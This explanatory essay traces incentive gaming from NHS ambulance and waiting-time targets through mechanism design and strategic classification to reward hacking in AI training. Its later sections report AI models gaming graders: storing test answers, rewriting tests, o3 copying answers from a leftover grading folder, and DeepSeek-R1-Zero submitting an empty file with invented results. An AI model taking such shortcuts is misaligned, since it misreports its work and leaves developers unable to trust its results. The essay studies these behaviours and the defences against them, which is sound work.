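# Detecting and preventing the gaming of incentive systems by people and AI agents

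## What counts as gaming, and why incentive schemes invite it

People game an incentive system when they raise the measure that earns them a reward without doing what those offering the reward wanted. Teachers, hospital managers, factory directors and mortgage brokers have all done it. AI systems do it too, because developers train them by scoring what they produce, and a score can rise even when the system hasn't done what the developers wanted. Researchers in economics, public administration and computer science have proposed many remedies, but they disagree about whether any can prevent gaming or only help to catch it afterwards.

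The English ambulance services of the early 2000s are one of the better documented cases. The government had told each service that by March 2001 it must reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. Only 3 of 32 services did so in 2000–01. From 2002 the government attached consequences by giving every ambulance trust (a local organisation within the National Health Service, or NHS) an annual rating of zero to three stars. Newspapers printed the ratings, and the chief executive of a zero-star trust risked losing their job. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that 26 of 31 trusts met the target by 2004–05.

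Some of this came from altering the recorded response times. Nothing medical or mechanical changes at 8 minutes, so a chart of the number of calls at each response time should slope down unevenly through that point, without a sharp break. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, which then reviewed NHS trusts, found charts with such a break. In the worst of them, the count spiked at 8 minutes and dropped just after. At one service, the inspectors learned that staff had "corrected" times of more than 8 minutes so that the record showed less. A reanalysis of the data for every English ambulance service then found the same practice in about a third of trusts. To check whether chance could explain the breaks, the Commission fitted a regression to the counts between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict the number of calls between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the trusts with a significant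 break, the actual number lay outside the 95% prediction interval.

The corrections explain only part of the improvement. The Commission estimated that even the most dramatic of them added at most 6% to a trust's performance, against gains of up to 20% since 1999. Wales and Scotland adopted the same target without the star ratings, and their services stayed below 60%. Bevan and Hamblin conclude from this and similar comparisons that if nobody has any reason to game a measure, probably nobody takes it seriously. On their account, a principal who wants a scheme to have an effect should expect gaming and build in defences from the start.

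### Principals, agents and proxies

Economists call whoever sets the reward the principal. In this case the principal is the government, and elsewhere it may be an employer, an exam board or an AI developer. The agent is the person, organisation or AI system whose behaviour the principal rewards. The true goal is what the principal wants, whether or not anyone can measure it, and the proxy is the measure the principal rewards instead. Gaming is raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the true goal, or that harm it.

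The ambulance target was a good proxy for its true goal, which was to save lives, above all after cardiac arrest. A Scottish study cited by Bevan and Hamblin found that only 6% of the cardiac-arrest patients it covered survived to leave hospital, and estimated that reaching them within 8 or 5 minutes would have raised this to between 8% and 10%. Other proxies are much less closely tied to their goals. Hansard (2004), the official record of the British Parliament, contains an example from Sir Andrew Turnbull, the country's most senior civil servant. The government had a target to increase the number of farmland birds, as a sign of better stewardship of the countryside. Turnbull pointed out that the easiest way to hit it was to breed birds in cages and release them.

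Principals have little choice but to use proxies. Ethics Unwrapped's *Incentive Gaming*, a teaching video from the University of Texas, explains that employers can pay only for what they observe, and they cannot observe everything. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some mortgage brokers earned a commission on each loan they arranged, whether or not it was later repaid. They found that they could earn more by relaxing the credit requirements, and banks and homeowners bore the losses when borrowers defaulted.

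### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem, Goodhart's law, began as a joke about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the chosen measure was often the worst affected. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his account of the episode, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

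Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier but a little less exact than Goodhart's, which concerns the relationship between a proxy and the true goal. That relationship holds as long as nobody acts on it. Once agents know that the principal will use their data to control them, they change their behavior, and the relationship may no longer hold. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out that the name now covers several distinct failures.

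Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, independently reached a similar law at about the same time. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. The last part goes further than Goodhart's law because it concerns damage to the work itself as well as to the number. Campbell's examples included American police forces under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. Burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed. This raised the clearance rate and gave the best deals to the burglars who confessed to the most crimes.

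Principals can be complicit as well. *Goodhart's law* notes that authorities often want to show that they have met the targets they set, and may not intervene when they see someone manipulating the result. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) suspect something similar in the NHS, where the organisations being assessed supplied much of the performance data and nobody audited it systematically. Most evidence of gaming was found by chance, through inquiries into other matters.

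### The forms gaming takes

Bevan and Hood took their categories of gaming from Soviet industry, where planners governed factories by production targets for some 60 years and managers gamed the targets throughout.

Ratchet effects arise when the principal bases next year's target on this year's result. A manager who does very well gets a harder target, and so has a reason to hold back. The economist Alec Nove said that a wise Soviet director fulfils 105% of the plan but never 125%.

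Threshold effects come from a single cut-off. An agent below it has reason to improve, but one well above it can let standards slip without penalty, so results move towards the cut-off. English ambulance trusts aimed to meet their 75% target but not to go much beyond it. Critics alleged that some met it by moving depots from the countryside into towns, where an ambulance can reach more calls in time. A principal can try to avoid threshold effects by basing each agent's target on its own past performance, but this brings back the ratchet effect, which a single target for all agents avoids.

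Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of work the target doesn't measure. A notorious English case is the Bristol Eye Hospital, which had a waiting-time target for new patients but none for follow-up appointments. Managers met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003) reported a parliamentary committee's finding that 25 people went blind or lost some of their sight as a result. The number comes from two years of the hospital's clinical incident forms, and Bevan and Hood think it is too low. The committee's chairman, Tony Wright, complained in Hansard that within a day or so the press had turned tens of patients into hundreds, and in one newspaper into thousands.

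A fourth form of gaming is falsifying data, where the agent changes the record without changing the work. The ambulance corrections are one example, and some hospital waiting lists are another. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Not all of this was fraud, as some junior staff had followed a wrong procedure. In 2002 another audit body spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

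Emergency departments gamed their targets in several of these ways at once. Patients were supposed to spend less than four hours there, and according to official figures, the share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Doctors reported that hospitals had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period of measurement. Some hospitals kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which tied up ambulances that other callers needed. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for anyone they admitted, and some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds. In 2004–05, the official figure for patients seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been. Gaming may not explain the whole gap, because the hospitals'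 systems for recording time were old and weak. The National Audit Office also found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied, so some of the improvement was real.

### Who games

Not every agent exploits an opening. Bevan and Hood sort health-care providers into four types by motive:

- "Saints" report their own failings. St George's, a London trust, twice drew attention to bad runs in its heart and lung transplants and suspended the programme itself.
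- "Honest triers" do not volunteer their failures, but do not disguise them either. The Bristol Royal Infirmary made no attempt to hide the very high death rate in its children's heart surgery.
- "Reactive gamers" broadly share the principal's goals and game the target when they have reason and opportunity. When the government wanted family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, many practices stopped taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead.
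- "Rational maniacs" do not share the goals at all and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing. The example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998, and who seems to have been able to stop when suspicion came near.

A target system works tolerably if most of the population are saints or honest triers and stay that way. Bevan and Hood could not establish how many of each type there were. In the studies they had, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed. They were more confident that the mix shifts over time, because an honest manager who sees a neighbour earn stars by gaming learns that honesty is a disadvantage. They call this a Gresham's law of gaming, after the rule that bad money drives out good.

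### Reward hacking

When an AI system games the score that developers use to train or test it, researchers call this reward hacking. Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and grades the program by running it on five test lists. A correct program sorts any list. A hacked one stores the answers to those five and prints the one that matches. Both get full marks, but the hacked program fails on any other list. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that some AI systems that write code go further and rewrite the tests.

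The training method behind much of this is reinforcement learning. The system makes many attempts at a task, and a scorer rates each one with a number. The training procedure then adjusts the system's internal settings to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. The developer's intent affects this process only as far as the score captures it. If a program that stores the answers scores as well as one that sorts, training reinforces both equally, and the system may end up storing answers if that approach is easier to find.

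The ways to game a score depend on how it is produced. Some developers train a second model to predict which of two answers a human rater would prefer, and use its predictions as the score. Length, flattery and an authoritative tone can all raise this score without making the answer better. Other developers use automatic checkers, as in the sorting example. These are harder to influence with style, but they usually check only the final answer, so a sound proof and a fabricated argument that reach the same answer earn the same reward.

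Wang and colleagues express the problem as a gap. Let r\*(x, y) be the true value of an output y in response to a prompt x, and let r̃(x, y) be the proxy score. The gap is

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

The proxy r̃ is faulty if it ranks two outputs differently from the true value r\*. Reward hacking occurs when training systematically shifts the system towards outputs that score high on r̃ but do worse on r\*. Early in training, the two scores tend to rise together. Harder training pushes the system towards outputs that were rare in the examples the scorer learned from, and there the two scores stop rising together. Optimisation pressure is how hard and how long a principal pushes or trains an agent to raise the proxy. For people on a bonus scheme, much of that pressure comes from incentive strength, which is how much their reward changes when the proxy changes.

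### Hard cases

A definition of gaming that covers both people and AI systems cannot depend on intention. An ambulance controller who alters a recorded time knows why, but an AI system in training may have nothing that deserves to be called an intention. Bevan and Hood call gaming "reactive subversion", and the word "reactive" suggests a criterion that doesn't require intention. The behaviour must occur because of the reward, either because someone foresaw the reward or because training reinforced the behaviour when it was rewarded.

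Honest failure is not gaming. One ambulance trust's chart of response times had a spike at every whole minute, not only at the 8-minute target, because staff often rounded to the nearest minute. The rounding may have improved the trust's results, if 8 minutes 20 seconds was recorded as 8. But staff rounded times across the whole range, including those where no target was at stake. Accusing them of gaming would have been a false positive, which means flagging honest behaviour as gaming.

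Whether teaching to the test counts as gaming depends on what is taught. Campbell described a scheme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. They defended this by arguing that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal, which in effect treats the proxy as the true goal. Hardly anyone accepted the argument. Drilling pupils on similar questions from other tests was harder to judge, and people still disagreed about it when Campbell wrote. Such drilling serves the true goal if it improves pupils' arithmetic, but it may crowd out subjects that nobody tests.

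Lawful behavior can still be gaming, as tax planning shows. A saver who moves money into a pension to get the tax relief does what legislators hoped. A company may be acting just as lawfully when it books its profits on paper in a country that keeps tax rates low to attract investment, but if it invests nothing there, it is gaming the system. Ethics Unwrapped asks where gaming ends and cheating begins. Under the definition used here, much gaming breaks no rule, and cheating is the part that does.

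Whether the principal foresaw a method also doesn't determine whether it counts as gaming. Under the official rules, the ambulance clock stopped when any approved first responder arrived, including a police officer or a firefighter. If a trust gives defibrillators to firefighters, who often arrive sooner than an ambulance can, it meets the target in an unusual way and saves lives, so this is a welcome solution. If it sends the same firefighters without defibrillators, the clock stops but the patient is little better off. Similarly, a sorting program that uses a method its developer hadn't thought of is a success if it sorts new lists correctly.

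Moving ambulance depots into towns remains hard to classify. Ambulances reach more people within 8 minutes, but people in the country wait longer. Bevan and Hamblin doubt that the policy's framers would have approved, but the target left it unclear whether the goal was to reach the most patients or to treat everyone alike. When the principal has left the true goal vague, nobody can say for certain whether an agent has gamed the proxy.

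### Preventing, deterring and detecting

Prevention makes gaming impossible or ensures that it never brings a gain. Deterrence leaves gaming possible but makes it unattractive through the risk of being caught and penalized. Detection means finding out that gaming has happened.

The ambulance services had more of the last than of the other two. An automatic clock with no manual entries would have prevented the corrections, but it would not have stopped a control room from downgrading a call when the ambulance was late. Staff at many trusts alleged such downgrading, though the Commission found hard evidence of it only once. The charts detected the corrections well enough but did not deter them. The Commission had named Wiltshire's service as one of the worst offenders, yet auditors later found that its control room had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and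 July 2006. By then the service had changed its leadership at least twice.

Detection usually relies on audits or monitors. An audit is a costly check of a sample of cases against better evidence than the proxy. A monitor is a person or program that reads an agent's actions or records and flags suspected gaming. Both can fail once agents know how they work. Tests on old records show that a statistical check on deaths in family practices would have picked out Shipman in 1988. Bevan and Hood argue that if Shipman had known the threshold, he would probably have kept his count below it, while innocent doctors with many frail patients came under suspicion of murder.

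Five views of what to do about gaming differ over how much of this a principal can hope to achieve:

- Many economists look for rules that make honesty the agent's best strategy, and call a rule strategyproof when no agent can gain by misreporting what it knows or wants.
- A more pessimistic view, with a mathematical proof behind it, is that no imperfect measure is safe from gaming.
- Others would weaken the incentive or make it less predictable, as Bevan and Hood would by keeping managers unsure of exactly how and when assessors will judge them.
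- Those who favour audits and penalties accept that gaming will stay possible, and try to catch and punish enough of it that agents stop trying.
- The remaining view puts the trouble in the agent's motives, and seeks to select people, or train AI systems, that care about the true goal itself.

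## The view that honest behaviour can be made the best strategy

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that writes rules for people who have private information and interests of their own. Many of its practitioners hope to find rules under which no one can gain by gaming the system. Where they succeed, the principal doesn't need to catch anyone, which saves the expense of audits and avoids false accusations against honest agents. The principal can also publish the rule, because knowing it doesn't help anyone to cheat. If a rule is strategyproof, even a quick-thinking agent who knows exactly what everyone else will do cannot gain by misreporting.

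### The second-price auction

The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Economists call it a Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey, who analysed it in 1961. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces its use from nineteenth-century stamp collecting to online commerce.

In this example, the seller wants to sell to whoever values the object most, but can't observe how much each bidder values it and has to go by the bids. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction the winner pays their own bid, so someone who would pay up to £100 gains nothing by bidding £100. They bid less, by an amount that depends on their guess about the other bidders. If the person who values the object most guesses badly and bids too low, someone else gets the object.

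Under the second-price rule, that guesswork is pointless. Suppose a painting is worth £100 to one bidder, who considers bidding £90, £100 or £120. The bidder's gain depends on the highest rival bid:

| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding £90 | Gain from bidding £100 (honest) | Gain from bidding £120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £80 | £20 | £20 | £20 |
| £95 | £0 (loses the auction) | £5 | £5 |
| £110 | £0 | £0 | −£10 (wins and overpays) |
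| £130 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

No other bid does better than the honest one, whatever numbers are used. A bidder's own bid determines only whether they win, while the rivals' bids set the price. An honest bid wins exactly when the price is below what the painting is worth to the bidder. Bidding lower can only lose some of these profitable wins, and bidding higher can only add wins at a loss. But if the seller charged the third-highest bid instead of the second-highest, bidders would do better to bid above their true values.

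The guarantee also has conditions. Each bidder must know what the object is worth to them, regardless of what the others know. This is plausible for a painting someone wants to hang at home, but less so for an oil field, where a rival's survey may reveal something about how much oil is there. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, extend the Vickrey auction to such cases, provided that a single number can sum up what each buyer knows. They show that no auction reliably gets the object to the buyer who values it most if this condition fails. The seller must also be honest, because a seller who sees the bids early could push up the price by adding a fake bid just below the highest. And each bidder must act alone and under one name, because collusion and false identities can defeat the rule.

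### Paying for honest forecasts

A proper scoring rule does for forecasts what the second-price rule does for bids. It pays a forecaster according to the probability they report and what then happens, and the forecaster expects the highest score from reporting what they really believe. One such rule is the quadratic score, a version of the Brier score used in weather forecasting:

S = 1 − (x − r)²

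Here r is the reported probability of rain, and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports it honestly scores 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Reporting 90% to look more confident lowers the expected score to 0.75, and so does hedging at 50%. Reporting 100% lowers it to 0.70.

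The algebra shows that this works for any belief. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected score is

1 − q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

The report r appears only in the last term, which costs the forecaster nothing when r equals q and something otherwise.

Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the principal drops the square and deducts the plain distance between forecast and outcome. The same forecaster now expects a score of 0.58 from an honest report and 0.70 from claiming that rain is certain, so the rule rewards overconfidence. Even a proper rule works only if forecasters want the highest expected score. If a contest gives a prize only to the top scorer, a forecaster may have a better chance of winning with an extreme forecast than with an honest one.

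### The revelation principle

A general result called the revelation principle suggests that rules can be designed to support honest behaviour well beyond auctions and forecasts. Agents are in equilibrium when each does the best they can given what the others do. For any equilibrium under any set of rules, even one in which agents bluff, another set of rules exists that asks agents directly for their private information, makes honest answers an equilibrium, and produces the same outcome. The philosopher Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several economists, including Roger Myerson, extended it.

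The principal can make honesty the best strategy by making the strategic adjustments that agents would otherwise make themselves. Suppose two bidders enter a sealed-bid auction in which the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and each is equally likely to value the object at any amount from £0 to £100. In equilibrium, each bids half of their value. If the auctioneer instead asks for their values and enters half of each as a bid, honesty is the best reply to an honest rival. For example, a bidder with a value of £80 who reports £80 has an 80% chance of gaining £40, which averages £32. Reporting £60 gives a 60% chance of gaining £50, which averages £30, and reporting £100 gives a certain gain of £30.

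This shows only in a narrow sense that a principal can always design gaming away, because the honest version of a scheme has the same outcome as the original, including any loss that the bluffing caused. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), written for the public when Myerson, Leonid Hurwicz and Eric Maskin won the economics prize, illustrates this with a piano. Erika owns it and Peter may want to buy it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Erika has a reason to exaggerate its value to her, and Peter has a reason to understate its value to him. If each value is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000, under the best available scheme they trade only when Peter values the piano at least £250 more than Erika does. If it is worth £500 to Erika and £700 to Peter, they don't trade, although any price in between would have suited both.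 Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no scheme does better on average if both sides are free to walk away.

The principle also guarantees less than strategyproofness. Honesty is each agent's best reply when the others are honest, but it may not be if they aren't. According to the Nobel Prize explanation, a scheme can also have several equilibria, some much worse than the one its designer intended. Maskin began a line of work on designing schemes in which every equilibrium is good.

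### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard and Satterthwaite independently proved the best-known limit on strategyproof rules in the 1970s. Their theorem concerns voting rules that meet these conditions:

- Each voter submits a ranking of the options, and may hold any ranking at all.
- The rule picks one winner from the rankings without using chance.
- At least three of the options can win.

Under these conditions, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's first choice always wins. Under every other rule, some voter will sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

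A voter can sometimes get a better result by voting dishonestly. In a committee of nine, four members favour option A, four favour B, and one favours C, with B as second choice and A last. Each member votes for one option, and ties go to the option that comes first alphabetically. If everyone votes honestly, A and B tie and A wins. If C's supporter votes for B instead, B wins by five votes to four, which that member prefers to A winning.

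A designer who wants a strategyproof rule has to give up one of the conditions. With only two options, a simple majority vote is strategyproof. If the rule may use chance, the committee can adopt the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot, but eight of the nine members may dislike that choice.

Limiting what agents can want is usually more promising. Suppose three flatmates want the thermostat at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each is less happy the further the setting is from their ideal. If they use the median request, the thermostat is set to 20. The flatmate who wants 23 would change nothing by asking for 30, and would only make the room colder by asking for less than 20. If they used the average instead, that flatmate could get 23 by asking for 31. Similarly, the theorem does not apply to the second-price auction, because bidders are assumed to care only about whether they get the object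 and what they pay. But the designer has to know that such an assumption holds, and someone who sets targets for a hospital or a school seldom knows as much about what the managers want.

### Hidden effort and forged evidence

All these rules deal with agents who misreport what they know or want, but much of the gaming in schools, hospitals and AI training takes other forms.

One gap in this view is hidden effort. A council can get honest estimates of the cost of a bridge by giving the contract to the lowest bidder and paying the second-lowest bid, but this doesn't stop the winner from using cheap concrete. To reward good concrete, the council has to measure its quality, and the builder can game whatever proxy it uses.

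Forged evidence can also defeat a scoring rule, so the rule works only if someone other than the forecaster records the weather. A forecaster who also reads the rain gauge can forecast rain with certainty, write down that it rained, and get a perfect score every day. The English ambulance trusts were in much the same position because they recorded their own response times, and a better formula for the star ratings would not have fixed that.

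### Raising the pass mark

Some evidence can be faked, but only with effort or money. A principal who knows how much faking takes can allow for it in advance, as *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) proposes. Its opening example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well, and so decides to admit pupils on that basis. Parents can then fill an attic with unread books to get their children admitted.

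The paper treats admission as a game with two moves. The principal first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. Each applicant then sees the rule and may alter their record if getting in is worth more to them than the money or effort this takes. The principal wants to judge applicants by their original records.

Suppose a college wants to admit everyone whose true score is at least 70. A place is worth £1,000 to each applicant, and coaching that raises the score without teaching anything costs £100 a point, so nobody will buy more than 10 points. If the college sets the pass mark at 70, everyone with a true score of 60 or more gets in. If it sets the mark at 80, an applicant with a true score of 70 buys 10 points and passes, while one with 69 would need 11 and doesn't buy any. The college then admits exactly the people it wanted, even though the rule is public and many of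 the scores are inflated.

Real applicants differ in many ways at once, and the college would have to learn from past cases which of them are good. Hardt and colleagues give a fast method that comes close to the best possible rule when costs have a simple structure, as with the books, where the cost of going from 50 to 100 is the price of 50 more. For costs in general, they prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that no fast method exists for all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a similar assumption, no fast method can find even a local optimum in the general case, meaning a rule that no small change would improve.

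The idea can still help when the principal knows the costs only roughly. Hardt and colleagues tested it on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were labelled as spam. They assigned a rough cost to changing each of 15 features. A spammer can easily make a post longer, but removing the link defeats the post's purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. But the spammers' responses were simulated, so the test shows how well the method tolerates errors in the costs and gives little evidence about whether real spammers behave as the model assumes.

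### What the higher mark costs honest applicants

The pass mark of 80 protects the college, but it doesn't make honesty the applicants' best strategy. Someone with a true score of 72 deserves a place but will be turned away unless they spend £800 on worthless coaching. Before the college raised the mark, they could have got in without it.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden, which they define as the average amount that qualified people must spend to be accepted. They prove, under fairly general assumptions about costs, that the burden rises whenever a principal becomes more accurate by guarding against gaming. They recommend considering pass marks between the two extremes. With a pass mark of 75, an applicant with a true score of 70 spends £500 instead of £1,000, but the college also admits people whose true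 scores are between 65 and 69.

The burden may also fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. If a lender raises its cut-off to guard against gaming, creditworthy Black applicants therefore have to gain more points, on average, than creditworthy white applicants, and the gap widens as the cut-off rises. Milli and colleagues used real scores and repayment records, but they had to assume how hard it is to gain a point.

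Matters are worse when gaming costs some people more than others. Suppose richer applicants still pay £100 a point, but poorer ones pay £200 because they have to travel or give up paid work, and so can buy only 5 points. At a mark of 80, the college turns away poorer applicants with true scores of 70 to 74. At 75, it admits richer applicants with true scores of 65 to 69, and any mark in between produces both errors. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves a general version of this result for a principal who must apply one rule to everybody.

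Hu and colleagues found cases where subsidising the poorer group leaves both groups worse off. In the college example, suppose the mark is 75 and a subsidy cuts the poorer applicants' price to £125 a point, so that they can now buy 8 points. The college can raise the mark to 78 and still admit every poorer applicant with a true score of 70. But a poorer applicant with a true score of 72, who used to buy 3 points for £600, now needs 6 and pays £750. Richer applicants also have to buy more points, and some lose their places. Only the college gains, because it makes fewer mistakes in whom it admits.

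### Closing loopholes in AI tasks

AI developers have an advantage over governments and colleges because they build the whole environment in which the agent works. They choose which files it can open, which commands it can run and where the grader is located. They can therefore often make a particular form of cheating impossible, whereas a college can only make it less worthwhile.

The usual measures block the ways agents cheat. Developers keep some tests hidden, because an agent can't store the answers to tests it hasn't seen. They make the grader's files read-only or keep them on another machine so that the agent can't rewrite them. Many coding tasks ask the agent to fix a real bug from a public project, and the project's version history may include the fix, so developers delete the later history. They also cut off network access if the task doesn't need it, since the same fix is probably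 online.

The last two measures address a large problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that the coding company Cursor audited 731 attempts by the model Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a well-known set of programming tasks. The auditor, itself an AI model, judged that in 63% of the successful attempts Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

### The hardening experiment

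*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the most direct test of these measures. Thaman gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek realistic tasks in data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file reconstruction. The models could run commands and read and write files, but had no network access. Each task had an honest solution and shortcuts of the kind that ordinary test environments leave open. A grader outside the environment checked the answers, and a separate program searched the logs for signs of cheating, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

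In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It found a folder left over from the grading system and copied the answers from it in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

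Thaman then added four defences, first one at a time and then together. The exploit rates below are averages over all models and tasks:

| Defence | How it works | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Grading files and leftover data are within the agent's reach | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs | File names change from run to run, or later steps must carry a one-off code | 5.2% |
| Step verification | The grader recomputes intermediate results | 4.4% |
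| Reduced file access | The agent sees only the files it needs | 4.1% |
| Protected grading | The grader runs outside the environment, and malformed answers fail | 3.8% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

The four defences together removed about 88% of the exploits. Task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference well within chance. Apparently the models rarely needed the shortcuts. When Thaman removed the leftover folder, o3 solved the log task honestly.

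This is good evidence that simple precautions work, especially as Thaman modelled the undefended version on common practice and planted no extra weaknesses. But the 0.8% includes only cheating that the log-searching program could recognise. Thaman manually checked 50 runs that the program had flagged and 50 that it had not, and found three false positives and no missed exploits, but both the program and Thaman could have missed a sufficiently novel trick. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

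Other results from the benchmark suggest that hardening a task once isn't enough, because models seem to take shortcuts more often as honest work gets longer. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard tasks did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones, although increases that small could be due to chance for any single model.

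Hidden tests may have a similar side effect. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploit rates jumped at the fifth step, the first graded on data the agent couldn't see. Thaman attributes this to agents having more reason to fake work they can't check. If so, hiding the tests stops an agent from memorising the answers but gives it a motive to look for another shortcut.

How developers train a model also affects how often it exploits tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same design and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning and V3's mostly on imitating examples. R1-Zero exploited 13.9% of tasks and V3 only 0.6%. Their later training also differs in other ways, so Thaman doesn't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning.

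All of this concerns tests of finished models. Training is a harder case, because a model that finds a loophole in fewer than 1% of attempts can learn to use it regularly if it is rewarded every time. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole, partly to learn whether removing the easy loopholes keeps a model from learning to cheat. The group's *Investigating reward hacking* describes early experiments that did not get as far as testing this. The models, from the Qwen 3 family, learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

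Rogero finds general agreement that hardening reduces reward hacking, but concludes that hardening usually can't prevent all of it, partly because capable agents look for new exploits when developers fix the old ones.

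## The view that no imperfect measure is safe from gaming

Some researchers expect agents to keep finding new exploits no matter how careful the developer is, because any proxy that differs from the true goal leaves something to exploit. Several have published proofs, but the scope of these proofs depends on their premises, a few of which are stronger than they look.

### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They start from a policy, which is a complete rule for what the agent does in every situation, including any element of chance. Let J₁(π) be the total true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) the total proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of available policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

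J₂(π) < J₂(π′) and J₁(π) > J₁(π′).

Two rewards are hackable if the set of policies contains a pair, π and π′, such that changing from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and an agent that improves its proxy score can never lower the true reward. The definition applies whether or not any agent would make the change. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict standard because nobody can reliably predict which policies a system will pass through in training.

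Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a true value, and the proxy gives the robot points for each room it cleans:

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Points | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the other two rooms together, but is worth less |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, but are worth less |

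Small omissions from a measure can be harmless, but it's hard to tell in advance which ones are. Even an unhackable measure can lead to poor results. For example, a robot that gets no points for cleaning the kitchen may never clean it.

### The impossibility theorem

The robot in the table either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also decide by coin toss whether to clean a room. In the table's first row, the kitchen earns no points. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin for the attic, it averages 0.5 points and a true value of 1.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its points rise to 1 but the true value falls to 1. The proxy was unhackable when the robot could only clean a room or not, and adding the coin toss makes it hackable.

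Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem covers any set of policies with "volume", meaning that it contains some policy together with every small adjustment to that policy's probabilities. If J₁ and J₂ both vary over such a set and are unhackable on it, then for all π and π′ in the set,

J₁(π) ≥ J₁(π′) if and only if J₂(π) ≥ J₂(π′).

The only unhackable proxies are those that give every policy the same score, which makes them useless, and those that rank all policies exactly as the true goal does.

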